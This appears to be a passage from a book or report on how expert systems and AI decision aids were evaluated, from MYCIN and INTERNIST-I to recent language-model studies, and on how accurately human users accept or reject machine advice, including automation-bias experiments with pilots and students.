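| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, but it beat the best faculty specialist by only two ratings out of 80, too few to rank one above the other. Yu and colleagues report a statistical test showing that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, and the student scored far below everyone else. The safe conclusion is that MYCIN did about as well as Stanford's specialists on these ten cases.

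In three cases, MYCIN's prescription did not get approval from a majority of the evaluators. Each time it prescribed penicillin alone, while many evaluators wanted two drugs until the laboratory had identified the organism. The evaluators split four to four on one of these patients, who had a meningococcal infection. Penicillin would have been effective in all three cases.

Prescribing drugs that would kill the organism did not guarantee high ratings from the evaluators. Faculty 5 covered every treatable organism but received only 34 acceptable ratings, while Faculty 1 failed to cover one and received 50. The hospital's own doctors also covered every treatable organism, but they had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

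Most evaluators accepted MYCIN's treatment in seven cases out of ten when they were blinded. This was about the same as in the earlier studies, so blinding did not raise its score, although those studies dealt with a different disease. Blinding made the comparison fair because the evaluators could not be stricter with the program than with people.

### What a score of 65 percent means

Without the human scores for comparison, 65 percent would look poor. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, reanalyzed the ratings in 1979 to see how much of the shortfall came from the evaluators. He found that any two evaluators agreed on a prescription 59 percent of the time, on average. That is very low, because 428 of the 800 ratings were favourable, and two people who accepted prescriptions at random at that rate would agree about half the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, between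 three and five of the eight evaluators approved, so there was no clear verdict.

Letsinger looked for a pattern that would let him correct for the disagreement. He considered whether some evaluators were stricter than others, whether the panel contained rival schools of thought, and whether a few odd cases caused most of the disagreement, but none of these explained much. In 22 instances, an evaluator also rated identical treatments for the same patient differently, sometimes apparently because the doses differed, although evaluators had been instructed to ignore doses.

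He also scored the evaluators as if they had been prescribers, with their colleagues as judges. They averaged about 70 percent, and half of them scored above MYCIN. A realistic top mark was therefore nearer 70 or 80 than 100, and MYCIN was good but not the best in the field. The evaluators were supposed to write down their own treatment before turning the page to the ten prescriptions, but nobody could enforce that order, and the list may have reminded some of them of a drug they would have left out.

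Disagreement on this scale pulls everyone's score towards the middle and hides real differences. The number of cases was also small. A program that missed a treatable organism in one case out of ten would still get through ten cases without a miss about 35 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues accept this limitation, attribute it to the time the evaluators needed, and point out that the team had tried the program on several hundred other cases.

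The disagreement also makes it hard to measure how well people check advice. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and some of the best-qualified people in the country could not agree on that for about half of these prescriptions.

### INTERNIST-I and the pathologist's answer

Diagnosis is easier to grade than treatment, since a pathologist can often establish what a patient had. In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested INTERNIST-I on cases from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, a physician reasons aloud about a difficult patient from Massachusetts General Hospital, and a pathologist then gives the answer. The developers had used many cases from this series to build INTERNIST-I, so they tested it on cases from 1969, a year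 they had never run through it, and did not change its knowledge base during the test.

The evaluators kept 19 of the year's first 42 cases. In the other 23, at least one of the main diagnoses was missing from the knowledge base, so the program could not have named it. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-I found 25 of them, the treating doctors found 28, and the discussants found 35. These totals include tentative diagnoses, where the correct disease came first on an unresolved list. The program also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, while the treating doctors and the discussants each named 13.

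Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. Its most common fault, which they counted six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one patient, it attributed low blood potassium to a brain disturbance that comes with liver failure. Low potassium can help bring on that disturbance, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. Instead it treated the finding as explained and did not consider it further. It also could not revisit a diagnosis once it had made one.

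Leaving out the 23 cases was fair if the aim was to test the program's reasoning, but a doctor using the program could not exclude such cases because she would not yet know which disease the patient had. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Even at 75 percent, a patient with three such diagnoses would have all three covered only 42 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The published scores cover only cases within the program's limits, and more than half of the cases in the series fell outside them.

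### Four programs and the Greek oracle

By the 1990s physicians could buy diagnostic programs. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and INTERNIST-I's successor, QMR. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses for every case.

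The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 to 71 percent, and no program was best on every measure. On average, only 19 to 37 percent of the programs' suggestions were relevant. The programs listed fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable, but each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but judged relevant when they saw them.

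Berner and colleagues advised that the programs were suitable for physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. The advice is sensible, but it depends on a skill that the study did not measure.

Two of QMR's developers had already given up on programs that work out a case alone. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that diagnostic expert systems had not been widely adopted partly because early developers were too ambitious about what a program should do. In the oracle model, the doctor hands over the whole case and waits for the program's diagnosis. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that a consultation with INTERNIST-I typically took a clinician 60 to 90 minutes. It also met a need that few clinicians had,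 since most keep some diagnostic ability even when a case is difficult.

QMR answered smaller questions in seconds or minutes. A doctor could ask which findings would best confirm a disease she suspected. She could also enter a diagnosis, and the program would list the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were missing, and the findings worth checking next. The developers now regarded the clinician as the most important part of the process. In the 1994 comparison, however, researchers tested QMR much as if it were an oracle, entering a case and scoring the list of diagnoses it produced.

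### What the tests left out

All these studies scored the programs without users, on cases that someone had selected and carefully summarized. On a ward, a user might mistype the patient's weight or misread a laboratory slip, and would then see a single recommendation, without nine others for comparison. None of the studies tested whether such a user would have turned down the advice that the experts rejected, so even an excellent score did not answer Woods's question about telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

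The developers replied that a program had to be shown competent before anyone could usefully study its use. *The Problem of Evaluation* sets out nine stages from first design to general release, with a formal test of the advice as the fourth and a test of its acceptability to users as the fifth. If doctors reject a program already shown to give good advice, the cause must be something else, perhaps the wording of its questions or the keyboard. Without the earlier test, nobody could rule out bad advice as the reason. Miller also argues from patient safety. He calls tests on artificial cases or in artificial settings "in vitro" and tests in actual care "in vivo", and holds that a program should pass in vitro tests before it is used with patients.

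The safety argument alone would justify this order, but in practice most projects never got far enough for the order to matter. MYCIN's developers could name only a few systems that had reached the fourth stage, chiefly their own and PROSPECTOR, and essentially none that had gone through a formal test with users. A program would pass the fifth stage if doctors liked it and followed its advice, including the wrong advice, so passing didn't show that they checked the advice well. A later study of the program's effect on patient care might detect the harm, but none of the nine stages specifically measures how often users catch an error.

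### From grading the program to watching the user

Some tests of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now combine both steps. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, researchers gave four models the same 40 cases, based on diseases from China's catalogue of rare diseases, and chose one model to represent the group. Then 42 orthopaedic physicians, 15 of them senior, diagnosed the cases without help. Later the same day, they diagnosed all 40 again with the model's suggestions, which gave one main diagnosis and five alternatives for each case. The researchers had warned them that the suggestions might be incomplete or wrong.

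In this design, the researchers measured diagnostic accuracy instead of using a panel of blind graders like the one that judged MYCIN. This avoids most of the disagreement Letsinger found but limits the test to questions with a known answer. The physicians' role changed more. Yu and colleagues only compared the program with Stanford's doctors, whereas these physicians also used the program, so the researchers could compare each one's diagnoses before and after the advice. However, part of any improvement might come from seeing the case a second time, and a physician who has just read a warning is probably more careful than one at the end of a long shift.

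## When a human check improves on the system alone

Tests that include users can show that a doctor with a program is less accurate than the program alone. David Woods warned of this in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), when almost no such tests existed. The designers of what he called a machine expert put their effort into the program and left the user only to type in facts and filter out poor solutions.

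The user is also responsible for the outcome. She has the authority to override the program in principle, but Woods doubted that she has it in practice. If the penalty for a mistaken override is too high, she will follow the program whatever the case. Or she may protect herself by rejecting all its advice and finding reasons to call the program unreliable. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double-bind. Doctors usually avoid it with human specialists, because a doctor who refers a patient generally hands over both responsibility and authority.

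Woods wrote that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. A user might notice that an answer looks odd for its type of problem, or remember that the program usually fails in a certain situation. Both take some expertise, which Woods feared users might lose if the program did most of the work.

Rejecting an answer also leaves the user with a problem to solve. Woods quotes an account of circuit design software that would lay out a whole integrated circuit and then stop with five wires unconnected. The engineer who had to finish the job didn't know why the program had put anything where it did, so he had to rethink the layout from the beginning.

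### The arithmetic of accepting and rejecting

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, turned the problem into a short calculation. Let a be the accuracy of the advice, h the chance that the user accepts correct advice, and f the chance that she accepts wrong advice. If she rejects the advice, she has to find her own answer. Let u₁ be her accuracy after rejecting correct advice and u₂ her accuracy after rejecting wrong advice. Then:

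joint accuracy = ah + a(1 − h)u₁ + (1 − a)(1 − f)u₂

The user can reach the right answer by accepting correct advice, by rejecting correct advice and finding a correct answer anyway, or by rejecting wrong advice and finding a correct answer. Her detection rate is 1 − f, and her false rejection rate is 1 − h.

In their first example, the program is right 70 percent of the time and the user is right 60 percent of the time without it. She can't tell good recommendations from bad, so she accepts half of each, which makes h and f both 0.5. Considering the advice takes time, so her accuracy after a rejection drops to 40 percent. The joint accuracy is 0.35 + 0.14 + 0.06, or 55 percent, compared with 60 percent if she ignored the program and 70 percent if she accepted every recommendation.

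The lost time explains only part of this. If she kept her full 60 percent after a rejection, the result would be 65 percent, still below the program's 70. Someone who accepts advice at random gets a weighted average of the program's accuracy and her own, which can't exceed the higher of the two. Woods's double-bind produces the extreme cases, in which a user either never dares to override the program and gets its accuracy, or always rejects its advice and gets her own.

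Recognizing a bad answer, such as an XCON configuration that puts a board in an impossible slot, is often easier than producing a good one. Lehner and colleagues therefore went too far when they thought it reasonable to assume, without strong evidence to the contrary, that users can't tell good advice from bad. They argued that a user who could would be outperforming a stronger problem solver before she had even worked on the problem.

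Lehner and colleagues then gave the user some ability to tell correct advice from wrong, so that she accepts 70 percent of the correct advice and 30 percent of the wrong advice. If she is right 40 percent of the time after rejecting advice, she and the system together are right 66 percent of the time. Lehner and colleagues present this as a benefit, and it does improve on the 60 percent she manages alone, but she would have been right 70 percent of the time if she had accepted all the advice.

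In two of their other examples, the user and the program together are right more often than either is alone. In the first, the program is right only 55 percent of the time, but the user accepts 90 percent of its correct advice and only 10 percent of its wrong advice, so together they are right 68 percent of the time. In the second, the user knows her own limits rather than the program's. She correctly predicts whether she would solve a problem herself 70 percent of the time, and consults the program, which is also right 70 percent of the time, only when she expects to fail. Together they are right 74 percent of the time, assuming that the prediction takes no time and that the program's errors are unrelated to hers.

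A user can lose a lot of accuracy by overruling a good program. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive with help from an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, but the participants were right only 76 percent of the time.

### How many correct answers a checker can afford to reject

Accepting everything gives an accuracy of a, so checking is worthwhile only if the joint accuracy is higher than a. Subtracting the correct advice that she accepts from both sides leaves:

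(1 − a)(1 − f)u₂ > a(1 − h)(1 − u₁)

The left side is the share of cases in which she replaces a wrong answer with a right one. The right side is the share in which she replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

In the example with the 70 percent program, the user detects 70 percent of the program's errors, and when she rejects an answer, her own is right 40 percent of the time. Under the condition, she can reject up to 20 percent of the correct answers. She rejects 30 percent, so she does worse than the program.

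Now suppose that the program is right 95 percent of the time, roughly the accuracy claimed for XCON, and the user performs as before. In 1,000 cases the program gives 50 wrong answers, of which she rejects 35 and repairs 14. Each correct answer she rejects has a 60 percent chance of ending up wrong, so she breaks even at about 23 mistaken rejections, or 2.5 percent of the 950 correct answers. Beyond that, her checking does more harm than good. Even if she detected all 50 errors, she would break even at only about 33 mistaken rejections.

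This limit depends heavily on her own skill. If she is right 60 percent of the time after a rejection, she can reject 52 correct answers. At 80 percent she can reject 140, because she fixes more of the errors and usually recovers from her mistaken rejections. She can improve on the program without being more accurate than it, provided their errors differ.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A user who rejects more of the program's errors may be better at recognizing them, or she may just reject more answers of every kind. Woods suggested separating these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method for studying how well observers pick out a signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, from background noise. Here the signal is a wrong answer, sensitivity is the user's ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones, and the criterion is how much evidence she needs before she rejects an answer.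 Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (2000), note that the method can measure a person, a machine or the two together.

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), it is the distance between the averages of two bell curves, one for signal and one for noise, measured in standard deviations. In Lehner's notation:

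d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A user who accepts advice at random has a d′ of 0, and one who accepts 70 percent of correct advice and 30 percent of wrong advice has a d′ of about 1.

The table shows results for a more sensitive user, with a d′ of about 1.8, on 1,000 cases in which the program gives 50 wrong answers. Only her criterion changes from row to row. If she accepted every answer, 950 would be correct.

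| How readily she rejects | Wrong answers rejected (of 50) | Correct answers rejected (of 950) | Rejections that are justified | Final correct answers if she is right 40% of the time after rejecting | Final correct answers if she is right 80% of the time after rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 15 | 10 | 60% | 950 | 960 |
| Sometimes | 35 | 95 | 27% | 907 | 959 |
| Often | 45 | 285 | 14% | 797 | 929 |

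In the middle row, she rejects seven of every ten wrong answers and one in ten correct ones. Nearly three-quarters of her rejections are mistakes, because the program gives 19 correct answers for every wrong one. If the program were wrong half the time, the same rates would give 350 justified rejections and 50 mistaken ones per 1,000 answers. The base rate, or how often the program is wrong, matters as much as the user's skill.

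The last row has the highest detection rate but the worst results. A hospital that judged its doctors only by how many computer errors they caught would push them towards the performance shown in that row.

The user does best to reject an answer when, given everything she can see, it is less likely to be right than her own. If she would be right 40 percent of the time, she should be more than 60 percent sure that the program is wrong before rejecting its answer. The odds that the program is wrong are 1 to 19 before she looks at the case, so the evidence has to multiply those odds more than 28 times. If she would be right 80 percent of the time, the evidence has to multiply them nearly five times. An expert can therefore reject an answer on much weaker evidence than a novice can.

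Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed automatic alarms in places such as power plants and cockpits, where an operator investigates after the alarm goes off. Designers usually chose the criterion that gave the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods calculated that this was not the best criterion for the alarm and operator together, since the operator's workload and way of monitoring also affected the result. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the operator's best strategy is to require less evidence of a problem when the system has raised an alarm than when it hasn't.

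Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. Some participants were dermatologists or doctors who perform colonoscopies, and others were members of the public doing tasks such as spotting fake videos. If their answer differed from the AI's, people switched to the AI's 34 percent of the time when the AI was right, and kept their own 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of only about 0.4, with a strong bias towards rejecting the AI's answer.

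People and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those. Always accepting its answer would have settled 21 disagreements correctly, but people settled only 17 or 18 correctly. They rejected 80 percent of the wrong advice, mostly because they were reluctant to change their minds, which also made them reject most of the correct advice.

### When the user makes the same mistakes

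The 80 percent rate also excludes errors that people shared with the AI. In these data, the AI was wrong in about 23 of every 100 cases, and people initially disagreed with it in 13 of those 23. In the other 10, they had made the same mistake, so the AI's answer gave them no reason to doubt their own.

Woods pointed out that a person who checks a program by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers, which seems the safest way, becomes a redundant part of the system rather than a different kind of part. Engineers face the same choice when they install a backup pump. One of the same design as the first protects against a random breakdown but not against a fault in the design.

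Lehner and colleagues worked through an extreme case of overlap, in which the program solves every problem that the user would have solved. Whenever the program is wrong, she would be wrong as well, so u₂ is 0. Their calculation gives a joint accuracy of 67 percent, but it uses 60 percent for the user's accuracy at a point where the earlier example used 40. With 40 percent throughout, u₁ is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and the result is:

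0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.57 + 0 = 0.61

With unrelated errors, the same user and program were right 66 percent of the time. Lehner and colleagues call the effect of overlap small, but with consistent figures it lowers accuracy by five percentage points. Overlap also means the user can't improve on the program, however well she tells right answers from wrong ones. Even if she recognizes a wrong answer, she has no right one to replace it with. Rejecting it helps only if somebody else then takes over the case.

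Expert systems were especially prone to this problem because their rules came from people with the same training as many of their users. Lehner and colleagues therefore questioned the popular idea that a decision aid should solve problems the way human experts do.

When a person and an AI rely on the same evidence, combining their conclusions can lead to error even if each conclusion is sound. Suppose a doctor suspects a disease because of an abnormal blood test, and an AI that has read the same test then recommends the same diagnosis. If she treats the recommendation as independent support, she counts the test twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this mistake mathematically. In the model, a person who makes it still benefits from advice when her information overlaps little with the AI's. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes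 her decisions worse, and only a much better one helps. With high overlap, the assisted person is never the best choice, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. These results depend on people ignoring the overlap completely, so a doctor who knows which tests the AI has read should do better.

### What the formula leaves out

Lehner and colleagues did not claim that their model of how people use advice was realistic. In the model, the user either accepts or rejects the advice, and after rejecting it she works alone. A real doctor can order another test, ask a colleague, or accept the drug and change the dose. She may also learn from the program's reasoning before she rejects its conclusion. Lehner and colleagues replied that a program could supply such partial analyses without recommending an answer, and that the same arithmetic would apply to the analyses if they were fallible.

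The formula also counts all errors equally. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, because the first misses an infection and the second leads to unnecessary drugs. The user of the 95 percent program, who could mistakenly reject 23 correct answers before the check did more harm than good, could now reject about 233. A hospital might therefore reasonably insist on a check that lowers overall accuracy, but it would need to know which errors its doctors catch, because the ten-to-one figure doesn't apply if they mostly catch harmless ones.

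Whether a check appears to work can also depend on how success is measured. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked brief awakenings in recordings of sleeping patients with an AI's help. They typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual awakenings. But when they used a version of the AI that showed its reasoning, and used it for quality control, they often did better than the AI alone on the counts that matter to clinicians.

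Finally, the model holds h, f, u₁ and u₂ constant, but in practice users may learn where a program is weak. Lehner and colleagues cite an experiment by Lehner and Zirk (1987) in which even a basic understanding of how an expert system worked greatly improved performance. The program could also help by flagging doubtful cases, such as those missing important data.

### Choosing which cases people see

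If a program can flag its doubtful answers, people don't have to check every answer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this idea with members of the public who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The participants could search the web and earned money for correct answers. The AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without internet access. It gave each statement a probability of being true, which the researchers adjusted so that, for example, about 70 percent of statements rated 0.7 were true.

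In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement and made all the decisions. They were right 73.5 percent of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time. But when the AI rated a statement at 50 percent, people were right 62 percent of the time, while the AI could only guess. When it gave a probability below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people would have done better to follow it.

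Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design rules for dividing the work, and tested five of them on about 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when it is confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI when it is confident, people otherwise | No probability for the individual statement | 74.7% |
| AI in every case | – | 73.3% |
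| People in every case | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| People in every case | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People in every case | No probability for the individual statement | 68.9% |

When people decided every case with the AI's help, accuracy was one percentage point lower than with the AI alone. When they decided only the cases where the AI was uncertain, it was 1.6 points higher. This improvement came almost entirely from dividing the cases, since hiding the AI's probability from people on those cases made no significant difference. Lehner's condition explains the improvement. The AI's preferred answer on the uncertain cases was right between half and about two-thirds of the time, so people could make many more mistaken rejections without lowering accuracy than they could on cases where it was nearly always right.

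The participants overruled the AI too often mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Agarwal had previously found the reverse among radiologists, who judged their own ability fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. The cut-off points for amateur fact-checkers should therefore be tested on specialists before being applied to them.

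A person who sees only the doubtful cases still has to recognize the errors among them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions it got right but did not significantly improve it on the questions it got wrong. When the model was wrong, people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

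People have less to add when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o and could search the web. Sol alone was right on 86.4 percent of the statements. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probabilities, they would be right on a projected 83.0 percent. The best division of work between people and Sol would give people 13.9 percent of the cases, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, and would be right on a projected 86.7 percent. These projections assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as the 2024 participants did to GPT-4o's. Agarwal and colleagues also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them, so the projected gain of 0.3 percentage points over Sol alone may not be real.

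## Early experiments with wrong advice

Using Lehner's formula requires knowing how often users accept wrong advice. Between 1987 and 2000, several research groups studied this by giving people a system that was wrong or incomplete and observing how they used it. Most of the studies had few participants. In some, the participants were working technicians, engineers or pilots, but in the experiment with the cleanest comparison they were students.

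### Technicians and engineers

*Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine*, published by Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods in 1987, was one of the earliest of these studies. Technicians looked for faults in electromechanical equipment with an expert system that told them what to inspect or measure, took their answer, and chose the next test. Woods had complained about people being given this role two years earlier. The researchers did not need to plant a wrong rule, because the program's knowledge did not cover some situations, its instructions left out details that the technician had to fill in, and one mistaken reading could send its diagnosis in the wrong direction.

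Some technicians did only what the program asked. Others kept their own idea of what might be wrong with the equipment and judged whether the next test made sense. When the program made a mistake, these active technicians did better because they could notice the problem and work around it, while the passive ones had nothing to compare the program's requests with.

But the technicians had chosen their own ways of working, and the active ones may have known more about the equipment. If so, telling a passive user to take charge would not help much. The study also produced no detection rate, because it followed whole troubleshooting sessions rather than single recommendations that a person could accept or reject.

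Will (1991), in *True and False Dependence on Technology*, compared how expert and novice engineers interpreted oil-well tests with a faulty expert system. In these tests, engineers change the flow from a well, often by shutting it, and infer the properties of the rock from how the pressure responds. The interpretation takes judgement because different rock formations can produce similar pressure curves. Experts as well as novices ended up confident in the wrong answer.

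The experts' confidence matters as much as the error. An engineer who is unsure of an answer may run another test or ask a colleague, but a confident one will probably sign the report. However, the experiment used only one faulty program on one kind of problem, and it didn't show how the experts would have treated correct advice, which we would need to know to calculate their sensitivity.

### A flight planner that treated forecasts as certain

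Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested 30 airline pilots with a program for rerouting aircraft around bad weather. The program had a realistic flaw. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it would recommend a route through a gap between two storms without allowing for the chance that the gap would close.

The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each of three versions of the program. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the computer calculated fuel, time and altitude. In the version with search on request, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both tools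 and also displayed a recommended route, free of forecast turbulence and rain, as soon as the case began.

Every pilot worked through the same four flights. The poor recommendation came on the third, from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered along the route, some with tops at 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The automatic version recommended an eastern detour between two severe storms that might well have merged, although a western detour was safer.

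| Version of the program | Portland to Chicago area: chose the computer's route (reasonable) | Oakland to Joliet: chose the computer's direction (best) | Cheyenne to San Antonio: chose the computer's route (poor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Search on request | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Six of the ten pilots who automatically received the poor recommendation rejected it. The other four took the bad route, compared with one pilot who used the sketching version. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for this difference, but by an exact test, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time.

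The better evidence is in how the pilots reached their decisions, because they talked aloud as they worked. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out detours in more than one direction, compared with five of those who sketched and three of those who could ask for a search, so they did not accept the eastern route blindly. Several drew the western detour, saw moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of it, and ruled it out. They then went back to the computer's route because it was the only one remaining, without asking what would happen to it if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

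The Portland flight helps explain why drawing a route made pilots more careful. The computer's route turned south close behind a storm. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took it, often after looking only at the map of the whole country. The ten pilots who sketched a route had to choose each leg separately, so they zoomed in on the turn, saw how near the storm was, and wondered whether it might move. Six of them stayed farther north. The difference was significant, although both choices were reasonable. The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not noticed that this applied to the Portland flight.

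The program led some pilots to choose a bad route, but it also helped others avoid several inefficient routes that pilots sketched on their own. On the Oakland flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched went south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the four had not looked at the wind map. On the way to San Antonio, one pilot who sketched went around the storms to the east and burned 24 percent more fuel than the western detour needed. Another drew the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the computer, by picking whichever next point looked clearest.

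Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and their flying experience. This is weak evidence about whether experience matters, because only eight of the 30 pilots chose the poor route and only a large effect would have shown up.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a report to NASA, describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, considered pilots and dispatchers together. They concluded that a recommendation can change how a person sees the situation, as well as which solution the person picks, if it appears early in the person's own work on the problem. When it is a poor one, Smith and colleagues warn, it can strongly push people towards a poor decision.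 Airlines and other users of such programs usually keep a person in charge as a "safety valve" against brittleness, and this finding weakens the case for relying on one. (Smith later helped test a blood-bank program that waited for the user's own answer.)

### The same events with and without an aid

In the flight-planning study, a pilot who took a bad route might have chosen it without the computer's advice, as one of the pilots who sketched did. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues dealt with this problem by giving two groups the same events, one with an automated aid and the other without. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this work.

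Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit. They used a joystick in a simple flight simulator to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge went into the red. After two five-minute practice runs, they did eight sessions of a little over eight minutes each, with 100 events in all.

Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the map and gauges were always right, so the students could have caught every error by glancing at the correct part of the screen.

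| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid missed 3 percent of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 41 percent. The events can't have been hard to see, since the first group saw nearly all of them. This is the strongest evidence from the period that an aid can itself cause omission errors. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on these events at 65 percent instead of 59. The totals in the table add up only with 59, and 65 percent happens to be the share of wrong instructions that students followed.)

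Students detected about 35 percent of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all six. There is no comparison figure for students without an aid, because they have no wrong instructions to follow.

Even so, the aid helped the students overall. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled correctly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. These figures assume that the unaided students responded correctly to all 12 of those events, as the totals imply. If students behaved the same way however often the aid failed, the benefit would disappear once it got about 20 events in 100 wrong. They might well grow more careful before that point, although their answers to a questionnaire give some reason to doubt it. They underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right 82 percent of the time when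 the true figure was 94 percent, yet they still followed two-thirds of the wrong ones.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map, or who believed that it made them more accurate, made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. Suspicion may have led students to check, but it is equally possible that students who checked the gauges discovered more of the aid's mistakes.

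Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as cause for alarm about modern cockpit design. This experiment alone does not justify that conclusion. The students had ten minutes' practice and nothing at stake, while airline pilots have years of training in checking instruments and risk their own lives if an engine fails. A second experiment in Skitka's report, on crews and training, also used students. Professionals had to be tested in a simulator to find out whether they make the same errors.

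### Pilots in the simulator

Mosier, Palmer and Degani tested the effect of wrong advice in 1992, using a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75 percent of the pilots using it did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Only 25 percent of those using a traditional checklist made the same error.

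In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias* on pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. The researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. When they went back over the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of this attempt, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

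This doesn't show that an airline should make its pilots accountable, since the researchers' attempt to do that failed. A conscientious pilot may feel responsible and also check the instruments, without either causing the other.

More surprisingly, the more experienced pilots in this study were more prone to omission errors than the less experienced ones. Jovchevski and colleagues cite this as a reason not to assume that novices are always the ones misled. This may be because experienced pilots had spent more time with automation that worked, and so had learned that the absence of an alert usually means nothing is wrong. However, pilots with more hours also tend to be older and may have trained differently. The finding covers only omission errors, so it does not settle whether experienced pilots are better or worse at rejecting a wrong recommendation that appears on the screen.

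### Not looking, or looking and discounting

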